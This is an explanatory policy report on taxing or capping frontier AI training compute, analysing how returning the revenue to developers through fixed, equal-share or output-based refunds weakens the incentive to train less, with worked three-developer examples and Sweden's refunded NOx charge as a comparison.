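# Taxing or capping frontier AI training compute: incentives, and what happens when the revenue is returned

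## What would be taxed or capped, and what does returning the revenue mean?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and the companies that build the most capable models buy more of it every year. A government could charge developers for each unit of computation, or limit the total and require a permit for each unit, if it wanted to reduce this training or collect a share of the money behind it. Either policy raises money or creates permits that are worth money. Many designs would return some of that value to developers to win their consent, but developers who get the money back may not train any less. Economists have long studied the same problem in pollution policy, where the effect depends heavily on the formula for returning the money.

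### Training compute and how to count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then correspond to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

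Training produces a model, and inference runs it to answer users or do tasks. One answer needs far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that its inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training. Training and inference also compete for the same hardware. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. A charge on training alone therefore makes inference relatively cheaper for the same company.

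Developers have two standard ways to count training FLOP, and the guidance for the European Union's AI Act accepts both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved (their utilisation). The architecture method estimates FLOP as roughly 6 × the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) × the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mid-sized models, uses measured utilisation to put its larger model at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, from some 88,000 hours of work on Nvidia's B200 chip. Assuming a conventional 30% utilisation would have given less than half that count, which would make a large difference under a tax charged per FLOP.

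It is harder to decide which operations count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, among other things. Neither approach counts all the experiments a company runs before it commits to a design, which make up most of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only around a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. It puts the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A levy on final runs would therefore cover only a small part of research compute.

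The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Newer runs may well be larger. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described the model as its biggest ever, on more than 100,000 chips, but the company gave no FLOP figure. Assuming the run lasted ninety days, which is a guess, 100,000 chips as fast as the B200 would perform between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, depending on utilisation.

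### Thresholds already in law

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which rules apply to a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and places stricter duties on its developer. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

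None of these measures charges for compute. They use compute thresholds to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look and leave the rest alone. The larger Thomson model, for instance, used about a twentieth of the compute that would trigger the EU's stricter tier. Compute suits this purpose because it tracks performance reasonably well, a developer can estimate it before training, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that a government can deny someone a chip far more easily than an algorithm, and that a handful of firms control the chip supply.

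The same features make compute a workable base for a levy, but its main weakness also applies, which is that algorithms keep getting more efficient. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. A cap frozen at today's FLOP level would still let models improve, only more slowly.

Some proposals would ban training runs over a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements, four of which specify a ceiling between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Such a ceiling limits the compute used for each model but not a developer's total compute, since ten runs just below the ceiling would all be legal.

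### Why charge for it, or limit it

Economists' standard reason for taxing an activity is that it harms others. If a training run creates risks that fall mostly on people outside the company, the company will train more than it would if it bore those risks itself, and a charge can bring training down to that level. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider harms including catastrophic risk, higher electricity bills near data centres and the displacement of workers.

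It is unclear how much a slower pace would reduce catastrophic risk. In Gan's model, risk comes both from each increase in capability and from each month a capable model is in use. Slowing down by itself leaves the first risk unchanged and adds to the second, because reaching the same capability takes more months. The benefit comes from safety research, which has more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives. On this view, the value of a levy that slows development depends mainly on how people use the extra time.

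Racing between developers is another reason for a levy or cap. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so each may train faster than they would all choose together. A levy or cap that covers every developer changes the conditions for all of them at once.

A compute tax could also raise revenue. The National Law Review describes a "FLOP tax" on compute used to train or run models as one response to the income-tax revenue that governments could lose if AI replaces workers. It also lists the objections that the tax could discourage investment and that companies could move their computing abroad. Workers lose jobs when employers use a model, so a tax on inference, or on the tokens that AI providers already bill for, would address job losses more directly than a tax on training. The case for taxing training rests more on concerns about risk and racing between developers.

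### Levies, caps and three developers

Under a levy, the government charges a fixed price per unit of training compute, and developers decide how much to use. Under a cap, the government sets the total for a period and issues that many allowances, each permitting one unit. If developers may trade allowances, scarcity gives them a price. The government can auction the allowances, which raises revenue much as a levy does, or give them to developers, which is called free allocation.

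In an illustrative example, one unit of compute is 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million. Three developers, A, B and C, use 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 units a year, and the government introduces a levy of $0.5 million a unit.

The $1 million is a round number at the low end of current prices. At the speed recorded for Thomson, a unit takes about 190,000 hours on a B200. In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), reported rents of about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for that chip, which puts a unit at around $1.1 million. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate to $8.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and at that rate a unit costs $1.6 million. Both estimates assume the chips reach about 65% of their peak speed. At 30%, a unit costs $2.3 million to $3.5 million. Lower-precision arithmetic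 or a long rental contract can reduce the cost.

The quantities are large but plausible. Developer A's 5,000 units equal ten runs the size of Grok 4 and cost $5 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and about half of its compute went to research and training in 2025.

The example also assumes that each developer's compute use is inversely proportional to the price it faces. Economists call this a demand elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1%. Developer A's use, for instance, equals 5,000 divided by the price in millions of dollars. The levy raises the price from $1 million to $1.5 million, so every developer cuts its use by a third. The results before any revenue is returned are as follows (figures rounded):

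| Developer | Units without levy | Units with levy | Spending on compute | Levy paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 3,333 | $3,333 million | $1,667 million |
| B | 3,000 | 2,000 | $2,000 million | $1,000 million |
| C | 2,000 | 1,333 | $1,333 million | $667 million |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,667 | $6,667 million | $3,333 million |

The elasticity was chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. With an elasticity of one half, use would fall by 18% instead of 33%. Under Gan's baseline assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, a one-third cut in compute would slow research by only about 18%.

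A cap of 6,667 units would have the same result. Developers would bid for allowances until each cost $0.5 million, because the three of them want exactly 6,667 units only at a full price of $1.5 million a unit. The levy and the cap have different effects when conditions change. If demand doubled at every price, use would double to 13,333 units under the levy. Under the cap, it would stay at 6,667, and the price of an allowance would rise from $0.5 million to $2 million.

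### Why the next unit matters more than the bill

Developers respond to these policies based on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of compute. A company deciding whether to buy another unit compares what that unit will earn with what it will cost. Money the company owes whether or not it buys the unit does not affect the comparison.

Under A's demand rule, its 4,000th unit is worth $1.25 million to the company. A buys that unit at a price of $1 million, but at $1.5 million it buys nothing past the 3,333rd. If a flat annual fee of $1,667 million, the amount A pays in the table, replaced the levy, each unit would again cost $1 million and A would buy 5,000. The flat fee therefore raises the same amount from A without reducing its training, provided that A can pay the fee without running short of cash or leaving the business.

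### Where the money can go

In the example, the levy raises about $3.3 billion a year. The government could keep the money for general spending or pay it out to citizens in equal shares. It could fund public research or help people whom AI has harmed. For the latter, Faivre and Cen suggest retraining workers and upgrading local infrastructure, and they separately argue for spending on AI oversight. The money could also go to safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, should fund such research.

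If the money goes to people and institutions other than the developers, the next unit still costs A $1.5 million and the figures in the table still apply. Safety funding can make this distinction less clear, because a safety grant to A is partly a payment to A. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can advance capability.

The remaining option is to return the revenue to the developers under a refund rule, a formula that decides how much each one gets. The refund might be fixed, so that nothing the developer does can change it, which economists call "lump-sum". Or it might depend on something the developer controls, such as its compute use or sales. The important figure is the effective levy, which is the levy on one more unit minus the extra refund the developer gets for that unit. If the government charges $0.5 million a unit and refunds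 $0.2 million for each unit used, the effective levy is $0.3 million a unit.

Free allocation of allowances is the same kind of transfer as refunding a levy. A government that gives developers 6,667 allowances worth $0.5 million each transfers $3.3 billion to them, as much as it would return by collecting the levy and refunding all of it.

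## Does a levy still discourage training if the money comes back as a fixed sum?

A levy still discourages training when developers get the money back, provided that a developer cannot change the size of its refund and does not need the refund to pay for compute. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies would pay the levy, so each would notice its own effect on the revenue that funds the refunds. Some of them also spend cash much faster than they earn it, so they may need the refund to pay for compute.

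### Why a fixed refund drops out

Let x be the number of units of compute a developer uses in a year, and v(x) what those units earn for it before it pays for them. Each unit costs c to buy and t in levy, and the government sends back a refund R. The developer chooses the x that gives the largest value of

v(x) − (c + t)x + R

A adds units of compute until the earnings from one more unit, v′(x), equal the unit cost plus the levy, c + t. The fixed refund R doesn't appear in this condition because it changes profit by the same amount at every level of x. A flat fee would leave A's training unchanged for the same reason.

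In the three-developer example, with c at $1 million and t at $0.5 million, the levy reduces total use from 10,000 to 6,667 units whether the refund is zero or a billion dollars.

Suppose the government sends developer A a fixed $1,667 million, exactly what A pays in levy. A could spend the money on the 1,667 units it has given up, but they would cost $2,500 million at the full price and earn only $2,027 million under A's demand rule. A therefore does better to keep the cash. The refund still reduces the owners' annual loss under the policy from about $2 billion to $361 million, which is the profit A used to make on the units it no longer buys.

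The same algebra applies to pollution permits. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) shows that a firm with a fixed number of free permits cuts its emissions as far as it would under a tax. This holds even if the government bases that number on the firm's past emissions, because the firm can no longer change them.

### A model in which the refund leaves firms better off

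In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) pair a tax on automation with a fixed refund. The firms in their model use AI to replace workers, so they correspond to the developers' customers, but they face a race similar to the developers'. A firm that automates a task saves money on wages. The worker it lays off then spends less, which costs the whole sector ℓ in sales. N firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if the firms decided together.

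Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task brings automation down to the level that maximises the firms' joint profit. The tax equals the part of the loss that falls on rivals, where ℓ is the total loss from automating a task and N is the number of firms. If the government returns the revenue as a fixed sum, each firm also earns what it would have earned under full cooperation.

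Their formulas show how much the refund matters to the firms. In one of their illustrations, there are seven firms, and AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage. Without a tax, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though 35% would be best for the firms as a group. Either version of the tax brings automation down to 35%. Compared with no automation, a firm's profit rises by about 1.6% of its original wage bill without a tax, falls by 4.4% with a tax and no refund, and rises by 6.1% with a tax and a refund. Firms therefore have good reason to oppose the tax if the money isn't refunded and support it if it is.

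The result depends on strong assumptions. The firms are identical, they choose once and at the same time, and they know exactly how layoffs reduce demand. The basic model also holds wages and the number of firms constant, although the paper relaxes both later. Each firm assumes that its own choices don't affect its refund, and none of them runs short of money.

The firms in the model gain from the tax because they were hurting one another. But if a training run mainly harms the public, developers have less to gain from restraining each other and, like A, may end up slightly worse off than before the levy even with a full refund.

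### When a few developers share the revenue

A government may find it easier to promise a share of the revenue than a sum in dollars. Suppose it splits each year's revenue equally among n developers. A developer that buys another unit of compute pays t and gets t/n back, so its effective levy is t(1 − 1/n) per unit.

With three developers, the effective levy is $0.333 million a unit instead of $0.5 million. If each developer foresees this, total use falls only to 7,500 units, a cut of a quarter instead of a third. The dilution shrinks as the number of developers grows. The table below spreads the example's total demand over different numbers of them:

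| Developers sharing equally | Effective levy per unit | Total units used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | $0.25 million | 8,000 |
| 3 | $0.333 million | 7,500 |
| 5 | $0.4 million | 7,143 |
| 10 | $0.45 million | 6,897 |
| 200 | $0.4975 million | 6,678 |

A similar factor appears in Sterner and Höglund's analysis of Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, where refunds are based on output and the firm's market share replaces 1/n. They consider this factor negligible when there are many small firms, and the Swedish scheme began with roughly 200 plants. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. An equal split among five would reduce the levy's disincentive to train by a fifth.

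Developers might not take this into account, but the calculation is easy, and companies that sign compute contracts worth tens of billions of dollars would probably do it.

An equal split also transfers money from large developers to small ones. In the three-developer case, A pays $1,875 million and C pays $750 million, but each gets back $1,250 million. The government could give A a larger share of the revenue to gain its support, but that would further weaken A's incentive to cut compute use, because each developer's effective levy is reduced by a percentage equal to its share of the revenue. If A, B and C receive 50%, 30% and 20%, A's effective levy is only $0.25 million a unit, and total use falls only to 7,651 units.

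The government can correct for the dilution by raising the levy. With three equal shares, a levy of $0.75 million has an effective rate of $0.5 million and brings use back down to 6,667. The same correction works in the automation model, where the tax would have to be the full ℓ per task if the revenue were split equally.

The government could also announce each refund in dollars before the year begins and have the treasury absorb any surplus or shortfall. No developer can then affect its refund for that year. But if the government bases next year's refunds on this year's revenue, a developer will get part of what it pays this year back next year, which again dilutes the levy's incentive.

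### When developers spend all the cash they can raise

So far a developer has compared the value of each unit with its price. A developer short of cash may behave differently. Suppose it has M dollars for compute and would gladly use more than that can buy. Then its use is

x = (M + R)/(c + t)

and the refund matters directly, because every dollar of it goes on compute.

Without a refund, A spends $5 billion on compute before the levy and $5 billion on compute and the levy together afterwards. Its compute falls from 5,000 units to 3,333 whether it is weighing up each unit or spending a fixed budget. In such a case, a developer's reaction to a higher price would not show how it would react to a refund.

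When developers get all the revenue back in this way, the levy doesn't change their total compute use. Let X be that total and M their combined budget. They spend (c + t)X and have M + tX to spend. The tX terms cancel, leaving cX = M, so X returns to 10,000 units. If each refund arrives a year after the payment, use is 6,667 units in the first year, 8,889 in the second and 9,630 in the third, and continues to rise towards 10,000.

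Under an equal split, the three developers end up with different amounts of compute than they started with:

| Developer | Before the levy | Levy, no refund | Levy, all revenue split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 3,333 | 4,444 |
| B | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,111 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,333 | 2,444 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,667 | 10,000 |

The refund moves compute from A to its smaller rivals without reducing the total.

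Real developers would probably spend part of a refund on taxed compute and the rest on staff, serving customers or paying investors. If they spend a fraction f of the refund on taxed compute, total use is M/(c + t(1 − f)). With f at one half, total use in the example is 8,000 units. This is slightly below the midpoint between total use at f = 0 and at f = 1, although the effective price per unit, c + t(1 − f), is exactly halfway between its values in those two cases.

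### When only active developers get a refund

A fixed refund to every developer that trains models can still affect whether a company trains at all. Suppose the levy leaves C losing $300 million a year. Without a refund, C closes and the other two companies use a total of 5,333 units. If C gets an equal share of the revenue, about $1,111 million, on condition that it keeps training, it stays open and total use is 6,667 units. The refund doesn't change how much C trains if it stays open, but making it conditional on training keeps total use 1,333 units higher than if C had closed.

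A fixed refund could exceed a small developer's revenue. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent $312 million in the first half. A $100 million refund would have been more than either company's revenue over those periods.

The same payment attracts new firms. Sterner and Höglund warn that firms may enter a refund scheme to collect money or leave it to avoid the charge, and in Sweden the environmental agency decides who may join. In their automation model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income can make over-automation worse. It raises profits, which brings in more firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. A refund open to every active firm could have the same effect.

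A government can avoid both effects by choosing the recipients before it announces the levy and paying them even if they later stop training, but it may struggle to defend large payments to AI companies that no longer train AI.

### Do frontier developers lack cash?

Economists have long disagreed about how to tell whether a company is short of cash. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) found that investment followed cash flow most closely at American manufacturers that paid low dividends, and concluded that these firms had trouble raising money elsewhere. Kaplan and Zingales (1997) re-examined those firms and found the strongest link among the ones that seemed least constrained. Cash flow is hard to interpret because it often rises when a company's prospects improve, which is also a reason to invest.

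Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, separated the effect of cash on investment from the effect of business prospects. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies had less cash, but the prospects of their non-oil businesses had not obviously changed. They cut investment in those businesses anyway. A fixed refund does the reverse, adding cash without changing prospects, so Lamont's result suggests that even large companies might invest some of the refund.

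Anthropic looks the least short of cash among frontier developers. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the stock-market filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that only two companies outside banking had more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, its reserves would have covered more than three years of spending, even without the money from its public share sale in November.

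Anthropic was short of chips. Its filing describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

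Many of Anthropic's contracts also require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. For those chips, the real cost of training on them is the income they would have earned serving customers. A levy on training adds to that cost, and a fixed refund does not reduce it. Anthropic would therefore have reason to move some chips from training to serving customers, and to keep them there after the refund arrived.

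The company's position could change because it has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly seven times its cash, and about $70 billion of that is due within a year. According to Understanding AI, the company could struggle to pay if its revenue stopped growing. A refund might then help it keep compute it would otherwise have to give up.

OpenAI is closer to the cash-limited case. It is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

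In the spring, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future compute contracts if revenue grew too slowly, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". A company in that position could well spend a refund on more compute.

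Even so, unlike the developers in the formula, OpenAI does not have a fixed budget. It had recently raised $122 billion when Mint published its report. In 2025 it could not finance its own data centres on competitive terms, but lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's borrowing to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of that debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders accepted more risk on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such backing and would be repaid after the rest, in return for 8.5% interest.

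If developers can borrow at rates like these, a refund has much less effect than in the cash-limited formula. Suppose a developer would otherwise borrow the full cost of each unit for a year at 8.5%, and a refund lets it avoid the loan. Even if the developer could earn nothing on that cash elsewhere, the price of a unit falls by only about 8%, and use in the example rises by 8.5%. The levy raised the price by 50%, so the refund would undo only a small part of the levy's effect.

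Google and Meta have large profits from other businesses, but they are also spending more of their cash. Epoch AI projects that on current trends capital spending will exceed cash from operations at Google's parent, Alphabet, around the start of 2027 and at Meta around the third quarter. Even then, both could borrow or draw on savings, so they would not be in OpenAI's position.

A developer's overall budget gives a rough idea of how the developer might spend a refund. According to Epoch AI, compute made up 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, 57% of MiniMax's and 62% of Z.ai's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share was about 57%, based on the $17.5 billion of operating expenses given in Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

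A levy on training would apply to only part of that compute. Compute for research and development took about 42% of Anthropic's 2025 spending. If cash-limited developers spent the same share of their refunds on research compute, and the levy covered all of it, total use in the example would be about 7,750 units, compared with 6,667 without a refund. If the levy covered only final training runs, which are a small share of research compute, even less of the refund would be spent on taxed compute. These averages are only a guide, because a company may spend extra money differently from the rest of its budget.

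Chips may also be getting easier to obtain, which would make cash more important. In mid-November, Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that customers were renewing rentals of older Nvidia chips at up to twice the original rate. In early December, *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, reported that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40%. The decline is only a few weeks old and may not last, but a developer can more easily spend a refund on training when chips are available.

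The developers would probably respond differently, and an equal refund would then favour those with the least cash. Suppose A has plenty of money and treats its refund as fixed, while B and C spend everything they get on compute. If all the revenue is split equally, A stays at 3,333 units, B recovers to 2,952 and C reaches 2,286, which is more than it used before the levy. The total is 8,571 units, so the refund reverses more than half of the original reduction.

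## What if the refund depends on what the developer does?

When a developer's own choices affect its refund, the effective levy on another unit of compute is the levy minus the extra refund that unit brings. If the levy is t per unit and R(x) is the refund at x units, the effective levy is t − R′(x), which can be anywhere from the full levy to nothing.

The calculations below use the same three developers, with compute at $1 million a unit and a levy of $0.5 million, and assume that none of them is short of cash.

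### Refunds based on compute or levy payments

If each developer's share of the revenue equals its share of total compute use, a developer that uses x of the X units gets back (x/X) × tX = tx, which is what it paid. The effective levy is zero, so total use stays at 10,000 units however high the government sets the levy. Basing the shares on levy payments has the same result, because the levy is the same on every unit.

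If the government returns only 80% of the revenue this way, the effective levy is $0.1 million and use falls to 9,091 units. Raising the levy to $2.5 million would bring the effective levy back to $0.5 million. But because a refund based on compute works as a cut in the levy, developers would then pay the same net amount, and train just as much, as under a $0.5 million levy with no refund.

The rule may be harder to recognise under another name. For example, a rebate for "investment in domestic AI infrastructure" would work the same way if spending on training compute counted as investment.

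### Refunds based on market share

A government could instead divide the revenue according to what each developer produces. Sterner and Höglund worked out how this affects polluters, and their analysis carries over if training compute takes the place of emissions. Let q be a developer's output, Q the industry's output and p the price. Let c(x, q) be the cost of producing q with x units of compute, including the cost of buying the compute. The developer's profit is

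pq − c(x, q) − tx + tX(q/Q)

Writing s for the market share q/Q, profit is highest when

−∂c/∂x = t(1 − s)

p = ∂c/∂q − t(1 − s)(X/Q)

The first condition gives the effective levy on compute, t(1 − s), which has the same form as under fixed percentage shares.

If the developers' market shares match their original shares of compute, and their output doesn't change, total use is the same 7,651 units as under a fixed 50/30/20 split. The largest developer makes the smallest percentage cut:

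| Developer | Market share | Effective levy per unit | Units before | Units after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $0.25 million | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |
| B | 30% | $0.35 million | 3,000 | 2,222 | −26% |
| C | 20% | $0.40 million | 2,000 | 1,429 | −29% |
| Total | 100% | | 10,000 | 7,651 | −23% |

Without a refund, all three would cut their use by a third.

*Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2003) examines such schemes when a few firms dominate them. A monopolist gets back everything it pays, so it has no reason to cut emissions. With two identical firms, the government has to double the tax to get the emission rate it would get if the refund per unit of output were fixed. In the three-developer example, a levy of about $0.82 million would reduce total use to 6,667 units.

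A higher levy doesn't remove the differences between firms. At the original levy, A's last unit of compute is worth $1.25 million to it and C's is worth $1.40 million, so moving a unit from A to C would create $0.15 million of value without any more training. But the developers lose only about $11 million a year more than they would under a uniform price that led to the same total compute.

The effective tax also depends on when firms make their choices. In most of Fischer's analysis, firms choose their emission rate and output at the same time. AI developers train a model before they sell it, which is closer to a second version where firms set their emission rates first. A firm with a lower rate then has an advantage in competing for sales, which gives it another reason to cut its rate. For two identical firms, the effective tax rises from one half of the official rate to nine sixteenths,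 or from $0.25 million to $0.28 million with this levy. Fischer expects the result to be ambiguous when the firms differ in size.

As before, the government could avoid the dilution by fixing the refund in advance, this time per unit of output, and having the treasury cover any difference. Every developer would then face the full $0.5 million.

### The hidden subsidy to output

The second condition above shows that a developer also earns t(1 − s)(X/Q) for every extra unit it sells. *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer 2001) describes these schemes as a tax on emissions combined with a subsidy to output. The subsidy matters because a developer can reduce its training compute by using less compute per sale or selling less, and a levy without a refund encourages both. When the refund depends on output, a developer with average compute per sale gets back as much for an extra sale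 as it pays in levy on the compute used for it, so it has no reason to sell less.

The total of 7,651 units assumes that developers can make the whole adjustment by using less compute per sale. If half of their response came from selling less instead, a levy without a refund would reduce both compute per sale and sales by about 18%, for the same one-third cut overall. With the refund, sales would barely fall, and total use would be about 8,740 units. If all developers needed the same fixed amount of compute per sale, total use would stay at 10,000 units under a refunded levy of any size.

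This matters little when the aim is cleaner production. A power plant can fit equipment that removes pollution and still sell the same amount of electricity. Sterner and Höglund estimate that a tax without a refund, set at the rate of Sweden's nitrogen-oxide charge, would have been under 10% of the cost of producing energy and would have reduced output by only 2–3%, so Sweden lost very little by refunding the revenue.

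A training levy could cost much more relative to output. Research and development compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's 2025 spending, so a levy of half the compute price on all of that compute would have added about 21% to the company's costs if it had changed nothing. A plain levy that large could reduce training substantially by making AI products more expensive, but an output-based refund would cancel most of that reduction.

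It is also unclear what cleaner production would mean for AI. A developer might use less training compute per sale by selling an existing model for longer before training the next one, which would slow the pace of new models. Or it might find an algorithm that produces an equally capable model with fewer operations. Both would count as the same improvement under the refund formula, but the second would do little to address a government's concerns about capabilities.

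The subsidy might still help, because firms with market power tend to sell too little and charge too much, and Fischer notes that a subsidy to output can offset this. But a government that worries about harm from using AI, as well as from training it, would be paying developers to spread its use.

The government would also have to decide what counts as output. Sterner and Höglund stress that the scheme needs a common measure of output, and Sweden used the energy each plant delivered. For AI, tokens are easy to count, but a developer would get the same refund for a token from a small, cheap model as for one from a frontier model. Revenue is easier to compare, but a company like Google sells AI as part of other products and would have to decide how much of those products' revenue to attribute to AI.

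Basing the refund on revenue also favours established companies. Suppose C is a young company with 20% of the original compute but only 5% of sales, while A has 60% of sales and B has 35%. C would pay $678 million in levy and get back $195 million. Together, A and B would get back everything they had paid, plus the other $483 million from C.

### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

The best-known test of output-based refunds is Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides (NOx), in place since 1992. These gases form when fuel burns and contribute to acid rain and respiratory disease. The government charged large combustion plants 40 kronor (about $5 at the time) for each kilogram they emitted, and returned the money in proportion to the useful energy they produced. It began with plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year and lowered the threshold twice, which brought the number of plants covered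 to 372 by 1997.

Measuring NOx continuously was too expensive for small plants, but taxing only large plants would have put them at a disadvantage. The government chose a refund because it removed most of that disadvantage and made a high charge politically possible. According to Sterner and Höglund, the scheme returned about 600 million kronor ($80 million) a year, and running it cost the environmental agency only 0.2–0.3% of the revenue.

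Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% between 1992 and 1998 at the plants that joined first. Plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 provide some evidence that the charge caused this drop. Their emission rates when they joined were similar to the first group's in 1992, and began to fall immediately. Sweden had already limited emissions from individual plants before the charge, but most plants were operating well below those limits.

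Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009), in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, followed the scheme for longer. The average emission rate fell from 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour in 1992 to 205 in 2007, but total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year because the plants' combined energy output rose by 77%. Part of that growth came from adding plants to the scheme, so the flat total doesn't mean the charge had no effect. Still, a large improvement in the emission rate can fail to reduce total emissions if output grows enough.

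Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that about a third of the NOx reductions in a survey of 114 plants came from adjusting combustion at little or no cost. Continuous measurement helped operators see which adjustments worked. The whole scheme cost 25 to 40 kronor per kilogram of NOx avoided, including monitoring and the side effects of other pollutants. The refund's distortion of output accounted for only about 3% of that cost.

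Some industries did not respond as economic theory predicts. By 1996, energy plants had cut their emission rates slightly more than would have minimised their costs, while pulp and paper, chemical and food plants had cut less. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that many energy companies had public owners with environmental goals, and that managers in the other industries gave their boilers lower priority. Compute is one of an AI company's largest costs, so developers would be unlikely to overlook a charge on it.

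The money also moved between industries. In a typical year the energy sector gained about 30 million kronor net, and pulp and paper companies lost about the same amount. Some paper companies proposed a separate scheme for each industry, which would have kept their payments within their sector.

Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues (2015) found in *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* that the charge significantly increased the adoption of equipment that removes NOx after combustion. They also found some signs that market power in the heat and power industry weakened the incentive to invest in such equipment.

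The refund can discourage companies from sharing what they learn. If one plant finds a way to cut emissions and tells the others, their payments fall, and so does the revenue that funds its own refund. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think this may have mattered in Sweden, where many improvements were small adjustments that no one could patent. Under an ordinary tax, a plant would have no refund to reduce by sharing such improvements.

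### Why Sweden is a poor guide to frontier AI

The Swedish plants were small relative to the scheme. Fischer reports that no producer had more than about 2% of the output that determined refunds, so each would have faced an effective charge of at least 39.2 kronor out of 40. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report a higher maximum of 12%, which one owner reached in a single year, but even that owner would have faced an effective charge of about 35 kronor. With a 50% share, A would face only half the official levy.

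The Swedish scheme also combined several industries, so a power company and a food manufacturer could compete for refunds without competing for customers. A compute levy would cover only a few companies, which sell similar products to many of the same customers.

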